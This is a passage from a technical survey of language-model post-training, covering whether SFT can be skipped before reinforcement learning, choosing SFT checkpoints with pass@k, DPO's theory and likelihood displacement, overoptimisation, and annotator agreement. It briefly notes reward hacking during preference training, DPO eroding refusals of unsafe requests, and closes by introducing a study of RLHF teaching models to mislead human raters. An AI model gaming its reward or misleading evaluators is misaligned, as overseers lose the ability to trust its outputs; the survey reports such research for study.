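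Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training reinforced the accurate copying that the pretrained model already did sometimes. It is less clear why SFT prevented this, since the pretrained and SFT models copied a text's first three words about equally often before reinforcement learning. The pretrained model did so in 1.3% of Reddit summaries and 10.4% of news summaries, and the SFT model did so in 1.5% and 9.4%.

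Most later projects, including InstructGPT, used a supervised stage. The 2022 project by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used context distillation, which needs no human-written answers. The developers give the base model a long prompt with examples of a helpful assistant, then train it to produce the same distribution of text without the prompt. This teaches the model the answer format and when to stop, using abilities it already has. Context distillation therefore substitutes for SFT on demonstrations, and the project is not a precedent for starting RLHF from an untouched base model.

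### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence that a model can do without SFT. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO for 10,400 steps on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several responses reached 86.7%. (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists 71.0% for the same model.)

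Two devices partly replaced SFT. A template described a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part in its own tags. A format reward, weighted the same as the reward for a correct answer, rewarded the model for using the tags. The base model's starting accuracy also mattered. If it had solved each problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 would have contained at least one correct answer. In practice the successes were surely spread less evenly across problems, but the model still had plenty to learn from.

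R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It was also weak at tasks other than reasoning. DeepSeek then built R1, whose training starts with SFT on a few thousand examples. Most of the reasoning in these examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a natural style, with human checks. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as mainly a product decision about what users like to read.

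The pipeline then alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. DeepSeek evaluated the intermediate models, which it calls Dev1 and Dev2.

| | R1-Zero: RL only | Dev1: first SFT only | Dev2: first SFT, then RL | R1: full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
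| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, but it has had no reinforcement learning, so Dev2 is the fairer comparison. Dev2 scores 4 points below R1-Zero, or about one problem in a competition of 30, and follows instructions far better. Almost all of that improvement in instruction following was already present in Dev1, so it came from the SFT.

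Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because Dev2's reinforcement learning included a reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowers performance. On China's 2024 national olympiad, Dev2 trailed R1-Zero by a wider margin, 73.9% against 88.1%. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions can limit a model's performance because they leave out reflection and checking. The olympiad result fits that argument, but the language reward or another difference in training could also explain it.

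DeepSeek did not skip SFT when it trained R1 on human preferences. The model had already been through SFT twice before its final reinforcement learning stage, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer training on them risked reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, *DeepSeek-R1* recommends supervised data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The paper is therefore a poor precedent for starting RLHF from a base model.

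### How far the result transfers to other base models

DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, produced no meaningful gain on AIME. As the models' responses grew longer, they became repetitive. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve, and DeepSeek advises anyone trying this approach to use a large model.

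Size can't be the whole explanation, since smaller models have succeeded elsewhere. The survey of reproductions lists two 7-billion-parameter models trained from base models, Oat-Zero at 43.3% on AIME 2024 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero at 56.4%. DeepSeek later raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math model to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's official instruction-tuned version. A base model's pretraining data appears to matter at least as much as its size.

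In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions each, before any reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the models answered the questions or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when given a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, which is unusual for models that have supposedly learned only to continue text.

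Templates also changed the Qwen models' accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

A team that trains the larger model with R1-Zero's template starts at zero accuracy. If accuracy then climbs to 38%, the training curve shows a large gain, but the model could have scored 38% before training without the template. Liu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy reasoning ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. A fair baseline is therefore the base model's score with the best prompt the team can find.

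Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them "SFT-like" already. The hypothesis fits what the developers have disclosed about using chat-style data in pretraining. Some Qwen models also improve even under random rewards, which is another reason not to generalise from them. Even DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call a nearly pure base model, had indirect exposure. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a large amount of mathematical reasoning. In these projects, "without SFT" means without a separate SFT stage, and the pretraining data already contained some of the same material.

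### Which prior behaviours matter

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a base model needs to improve through reinforcement learning in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two base models of 3 billion parameters with the same PPO recipe for 250 steps. Both started at a similar low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5 reached about 60% and Llama-3.2 only 30%.

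Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with the same behaviours but wrong final answers worked just as well. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%.

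The controls make this unusually good evidence about what SFT contributes. Longer responses were not enough, and the solutions in the SFT data did not have to be correct, at least where reinforcement learning could distinguish right answers from wrong ones afterwards. Confident wrong solutions would be risky SFT data with a learned reward, because a reward model may not detect the errors. Bad SFT can also be worse than none, since after fine-tuning on empty reasoning, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours that had helped it.

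*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports a more basic problem, which is that without SFT the output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to produce gains. SFT was necessary even though reinforcement learning transferred better to new rules and new visual conditions in the paper's experiments, which used a card game and a visual navigation task. This doesn't contradict R1-Zero, because a strong base model with a simple template can find the format without SFT, whereas a model that almost never produces a usable answer gives reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce.

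A fairer test of the base model's role needs open pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, released in late 2025, includes models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and its pretraining data are public, so researchers can check what the base model was trained on. Developers building a finished assistant still tend to start with SFT. Amazon's 2026 Rufus-Air recipe starts with it, as does the training of DeepSeek-V4's domain experts, even though DeepSeek had made the best-known case for skipping SFT.

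### Too much SFT, or the wrong checkpoint

The opposite mistake is to train the SFT model until its benchmark score peaks, assuming that the best SFT model will make the best policy. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. For Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

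Repeating the same examples was one reason a higher SFT score did not always lead to a better result after reinforcement learning. Eight passes over the SFT data gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse final result. With Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, while the final result stopped improving after two. But for the same amount of computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Choosing the shortest examples had a similar effect to repeating too often, because it raised the SFT score quickly but left less room for later gains.

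An SFT checkpoint's accuracy doesn't show whether it solves some problems reliably or many problems occasionally, and this difference affects how much it can learn from GRPO. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has higher accuracy, at 50%, but it learns nothing under GRPO because each group of samples is all right or all wrong. For the second, 99.7% of groups of 16 samples contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO can use the differences in reward to improve the policy.

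Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, separates the two checkpoints. At k = 64 the first still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. Given n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate for a problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers in 256 samples, accuracy is 1.6% but pass@64 is 69%.

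Kang and colleagues compared pass@64 with ordinary accuracy for ranking SFT models before reinforcement learning. They also tested loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model has memorised its training data. The table gives rank correlations with the final result.

| What varied | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
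| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows omit held-out loss because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Where losses are comparable, measuring them takes fewer resources than measuring accuracy, and a checkpoint with lower accuracy and higher loss than another is safe to discard.

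These correlations are strong, but the setting is narrow. The task was mathematics with checkable answers, and the final score was the best found over several runs and checkpoints, which favours recipes with more variable results. The Llama and Mistral models were already instruction-tuned, so their results show the effect of a second round of SFT and provide little evidence about skipping the first. The only base model was Qwen3-4B. SFT raised its score substantially, but more passes over the SFT data lowered its score after reinforcement learning, and in some cases it scored higher after reinforcement learning without any SFT. Given what Liu and colleagues found about an earlier Qwen generation, this may reflect Qwen more than base models in general.

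Heavy SFT on a stronger model's solutions can also leave little for reinforcement learning to add. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples from its R1 pipeline, with no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for the same base model after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without SFT. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. Most showed no significant improvement over that starting point. Two improved on the 2024 AIME but not convincingly on the 2025 one, and only DeepScaleR improved reliably across benchmarks. The paper attributes this to unreliable reinforcement learning recipes, but its comparison can't rule out that the SFT had used up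 most of the available gain.

### Checking a starting model

Before a long run, the team can sample 64 responses to each of 100 training prompts, with the template, temperature and length limit it plans to use. It can use the same samples to answer several questions.

The team first measures the success rate. If a program checks the answers and the team plans 16 samples per prompt, it computes pass@16 and counts the prompts where some samples succeed and others fail, because the policy can learn only from those prompts at the start. If the reward is learned, labelers can mark which of 16 responses are acceptable for each of perhaps 50 prompts. The reward model should not do this marking, because its judgment of unfamiliar text is also in doubt. A prompt with no successes in 64 samples may still be solvable, since that result only rules out success rates above about 5%.

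The team should count separately how many responses use the required format and how many stop before the length limit. If most responses contain a good answer in the wrong place, a better template or a few thousand SFT examples will fix the problem with far fewer resources than reinforcement learning. If 30% run into the limit, the reward model will be scoring truncated responses from the first update onward. Logging both rates during training shows how much of an early rise in reward comes from the policy learning to format and stop.

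Diversity needs to be measured separately, because too much SFT can leave a model that formats its answers very well but answers in only one way. The text-overlap score that Mukobi and colleagues used across prompts also works for comparing samples from the same prompt. If overlap rises sharply from one SFT checkpoint to the next while pass@64 stays flat or falls, the earlier checkpoint is probably the better starting point. For reasoning tasks, the team can also count behaviours such as checking and backtracking. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning from open base models, counts them with GPT-4o, using categories adapted from Gandhi and colleagues to suit its own problems.

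If several starting models pass, a short trial of reinforcement learning on each can expose crashes and formatting failures, but it predicts the final ranking poorly. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not perform best in the end. To choose between a base model and an SFT model, the team should train both to the end if it has the resources, then compare the final policies on the same prompts, using the template that works best for each.

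## Does DPO avoid these errors?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model to overtrust and no KL penalty to implement wrongly. But it still learns a reward from a limited set of comparisons, its β doesn't hold the KL to any value, and it needs SFT first. It can also make the preferred responses less likely while its loss improves.

### From the closed-form solution to the DPO loss

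Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the closed-form solution for the optimal policy to give the reward:

r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But β·ln Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β·[ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]).

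In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β·ln(π/π_ref), so at β = 0.1, a response that is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has an implicit reward of 0.3. This form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. The weight is 0.05 times β when the implicit reward favors the chosen response by 3 points, and 0.95 times β when it favors the rejected response by 3 points. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

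### Why limited comparisons still cause trouble

Preference data cover a tiny share of the responses a model could write. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest in RLHF, and the policy has to do so in DPO.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a minimal example in which one label ranks response A above B, another ranks B above A, and no label compares response C with either. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can do this by splitting its output evenly between A and B, or by writing C almost every time and A and B equally rarely.

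*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss does not constrain the policy on any response that the data collection never produces.

A reward model can also misjudge C, but an RLHF policy that starts writing C incurs a KL penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the optimal RLHF policy has a KL of at most 2R/β. DPO has no comparable limit. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the RLHF limit is 100 nats, which is far too loose to protect quality.

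An example based on their proof shows that a small error in the implicit rewards can move most of the probability to a response the reference almost never generates. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the reference generates each about half the time and C once in a billion samples. If DPO sets the implicit rewards of A and B both 0.1 points too low at β = 0.1, each becomes e times less likely. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to C, at a KL of about 12 nats. The loss doesn't change, because the error is the same for A and B. An optimal RLHF policy would generate C as often as A only if the reward model scored C about 2 points higher than A.

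### What β controls in DPO

DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its loss contains no KL term. Its β multiplies a difference in log ratios computed on a fixed dataset.

DPO's loss is lowest at a finite difference between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses only if labelers disagree about which is better. The same is true of the gaps between a reward model's scores. With one label per pair, as in most datasets, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, whatever the β. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 point between implicit rewards is a difference of 10 nats between the log ratios. IPO (identity preference optimisation), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed difference.

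A smaller β tends to produce a larger KL. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL clearly depended on β, but a 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher values than larger models with the same settings. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO.

Song and colleagues compared DPO with HyPO, their own method, which adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. They measured the KL of Pythia models trained with each method after one pass over the Reddit summarisation data.

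| Model | Method | KL (nats) | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller DPO model had a KL of at least 0.85 nats per token. Sun and colleagues' PPO runs did best at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, though on a different task. Both projects used LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't keep the KL small. The smaller model's gain in win rate is only about two standard errors over three random seeds, but the fall in KL is much larger than the noise.

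The implicit rewards in a DPO log are no substitute for measuring the KL on fresh samples, because they come from the dataset's responses.

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues sampled film review completions from the policy and used a classifier to score how positive they were. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL value, ahead even of PPO trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO can optimise the penalised objective efficiently. However, the setting was favourable because the same classifier labelled the training pairs, without human noise, and supplied the test reward.

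### Why the reference needs fine-tuning first

DPO normally starts from the SFT model that wrote the compared responses and also uses it as the reference. With a downloaded dataset, that model may be unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before running DPO, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and whatever model produced the data. They did this with Pythia 2.8B for Anthropic's dialogue data.

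If a team starts from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, the policy may almost never generate either response in a pair. DPO can then widen the gap between their probabilities without improving the responses the policy does generate.

DPO is also poorly suited to teaching behavior that the chosen and rejected responses share. Suppose both answer the question and then stop, while the base model tends to continue with more questions. A DPO update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, so its effects on answering and stopping largely cancel. SFT avoids this because it trains only on good responses.

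The policy and the reference must be the same model when DPO starts. Every log ratio is then zero and the first loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A clearly different value suggests that the code has loaded the wrong reference.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −10. After training, the chosen response is at −12 and the rejected one is at −20. The difference has grown from 0 to 8 nats, so at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. But the policy is now about 7 times less likely to write the chosen response, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

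Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" gained much of it. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the gains went to other spellings, such as "yes". The second case is harmless. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.)

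Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word as a vector, and training it to prefer one word to another moves its internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. Suppose each vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the difference is −1, so one unit of training changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −3 and +2. The logit of "No" rises by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 4 relative to "No". If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 85%, 5% and 10% before, the probability of "Yes" is now 86%.

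Making an unlikely response even less likely can also concentrate probability on whatever is already most likely. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Ren and Sutherland showed that the rejected responses dominate DPO's gradient and produce this effect at each token.

Razin and colleagues then tested a realistic case, training chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself, and a judge model labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO instead cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates also fell when the training used only pairs of two refusals or only pairs of two harmful answers.

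Displacement can also help. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write summaries with one, two or three key facts, and the preference data only compare one-fact summaries with two-fact ones. If training raises each summary's logit by its number of facts, the probability of the chosen two-fact summary falls from 33% to 24%, while that of the better three-fact summary rises to 67%. Song and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a falling chosen probability is natural when the best responses are missing from the data.

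If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, DPO almost inevitably lowers their likelihood somewhat. The responses resemble the reference's own output, so their average log ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that win rates first rose as this average fell, then declined as it fell further.

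Shifting probability away from preferred responses does more harm in mathematics, because few responses are correct and the probability is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this to earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning.

### Remedies for displacement

The simplest change is to add an SFT term to the loss, which penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by filtering the data. They score each pair by how similar its responses look to the model:

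CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²,

where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means more similar responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the chosen responses' probabilities most on the highest-scoring pairs and raised them on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

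For the refusal data, they normalised the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is wasteful if displacement is harmless, as it may often be in general instruction following. Using human-labelled responses from a varied set of models avoided the problem without filtering.

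Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested two variants meant to keep the chosen response likely, Cal-DPO and DPO with an SFT term. Each scored roughly half as well as plain DPO on the paper's two alignment measures. The paper recommends keeping difficult pairs but training on them differently. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

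A team can detect displacement by logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately. The difference between them is not enough, because it can be the same whether the chosen responses became more or less likely. *ACPO* (2026) illustrates the problem with models that read images and text. DPO and two variants ended with nearly the same difference in implicit reward, about 27 points, but with different chosen rewards. Under DPO, the chosen reward rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. A positive chosen reward means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model, so the fall did not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

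Log-probabilities don't show where the probability went, so the team has to sample from the policy and read the responses or, for safety training, count the refusals.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

The original DPO paper reported a slight decline in performance late in training, possibly due to overoptimisation. Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in 2024 suggest that such declines are common. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant that stops separating the two responses in a pair once they are far enough apart. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

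As the square root of the KL increased, win rates generally rose and then fell, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more than the exact formula. The test used 256 posts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single win rate because it recurred across model sizes and with a Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data. The largest model trained with IPO was an exception and showed little or no decline.

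Runs with a weak constraint often peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. A team that saves only the final model can therefore miss the best one, even if it trains on each example only once.

Among models of the same size, two of the usual training metrics, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs, did not predict the win rate. A separate reward model's test accuracy has the same weakness.

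Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from rising and then falling either, and at low KL the win rate was lower than with ordinary DPO. Length also predicted the implicit reward far better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, so a pilot run with a small model may exaggerate a length problem.

### PPO and DPO on identical data

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five preference datasets, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and took prompts from the same source. The averages cover 11 benchmarks in six categories.

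| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Truthfulness, PPO minus DPO | Safety, PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, where PPO-trained models more often worked through problems step by step, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher in safety, entirely because of the Chatbot Arena data. Training on those preferences made both models less safe than the SFT model, but the drop was large with DPO and smaller with PPO.

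The data mattered much more than the algorithm. Moving from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised both averages by 6.3 points. A team that can't afford PPO therefore loses little by using DPO, provided it spends some of the savings on better comparisons and evaluating checkpoints.

Other comparisons favour DPO. In the original paper, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. But DPO results can be hard to reproduce. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce the published baselines on Anthropic's dialogue data. With a second implementation, DPO failed to beat the SFT model and its results varied widely between runs.

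### Training DPO on fresh responses

Part of DPO's disadvantage comes from its fixed dataset, which a team can replace with new pairs as the policy changes. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and they paired a correct response with a wrong one. For general requests, a reward model scored the responses, and they paired the best with the worst. The models in the first column were trained on mathematics, and those in the other two on general requests.

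| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, responses generated once | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Fresh responses made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. They didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave 58.9 on Math500. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that samples only from the base policy does exponentially worse than on-policy DPO.

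Outside verifiable tasks, however, labelling fresh responses usually means bringing back a reward model, along with its errors. In *CroCo* (2026), a project on preference tuning across languages, offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to online training amplifying the biases of an external reward model. That explanation is incomplete, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and online training helped. The results may differ because the two reward models were not equally good at judging the text they were given.

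Online training can also remove safeguards that a fixed dataset provides. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, works well offline. Çağatan and Akgün show that it corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, an objective that often led to overoptimisation in their online runs. They suspect that the limited data and SimPO's target margin restrain the policy offline.

The size of the online advantage is also uncertain. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the generator every step added 5 points on Math500. On AlpacaEval 2, it added 30 points with GPT-4 as the judge and 22 with GPT-4o.

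## Can human labels and judge win rates settle whether a run worked?

Lanchantin and colleagues found a gain from training on fresh responses, but it shrank when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge, so a win rate depends partly on the judge. Teams usually validate a judge against human labels, but people often disagree about which response is better and sometimes agree on the wrong one.

### What annotator agreement measures

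Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while labelers who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Newer figures are similar. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, reports average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

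Agreement also depends on how a team trains its labelers. When Ziegler and colleagues' labelers compared Reddit summaries, they matched a researcher's choice only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labelers to match the researchers' judgments and monitoring agreement throughout. High agreement can therefore reflect shared instructions as well as a clear difference between responses.

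*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels, but the true limit can be higher. Suppose each labeler independently picks the more popular response in a pair with probability 0.84. Two labelers then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. A model that always picks the more popular response would match 84% of the labels, because it adds no noise of its own. Labelers might instead be unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could match more than 73% of their labels.

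Labeler agreement of 73% therefore puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers left out of training with 69.6%. The models may have been close to the ceiling or more than 10 points below it.

### Random noise and differences in taste

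Collecting more labels per pair helps if the disagreement is random. At q = 0.84, a majority of three labelers picks the more popular response 93% of the time. Some disagreement is clearly random, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

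But much disagreement reflects stable differences in what people want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, which could overlap. Level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth of each sample, and errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

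Reward models largely hide this division among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which use a 5-point scale. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where some annotators strongly preferred each response. Even a reward model that exactly captures a 60–40 split produces a one-sided policy. The split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by 58.

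A win rate also doesn't show how divided annotators are. A score of 55% can mean that everyone finds the new policy slightly better, or that 55% of people strongly prefer it and 45% strongly dislike it. To tell noise from real differences in taste, a team can ask annotators to judge 200 pairs again some weeks later. If they repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match their colleagues' only 70% of the time, their tastes differ. If both figures are 70%, the disagreement is mostly noise.

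### When raters agree and are wrong

More labels don't correct an error that labelers share, and RLHF may make such errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does, using two tasks with known answers. (A different Wen co-wrote *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for competition problems.

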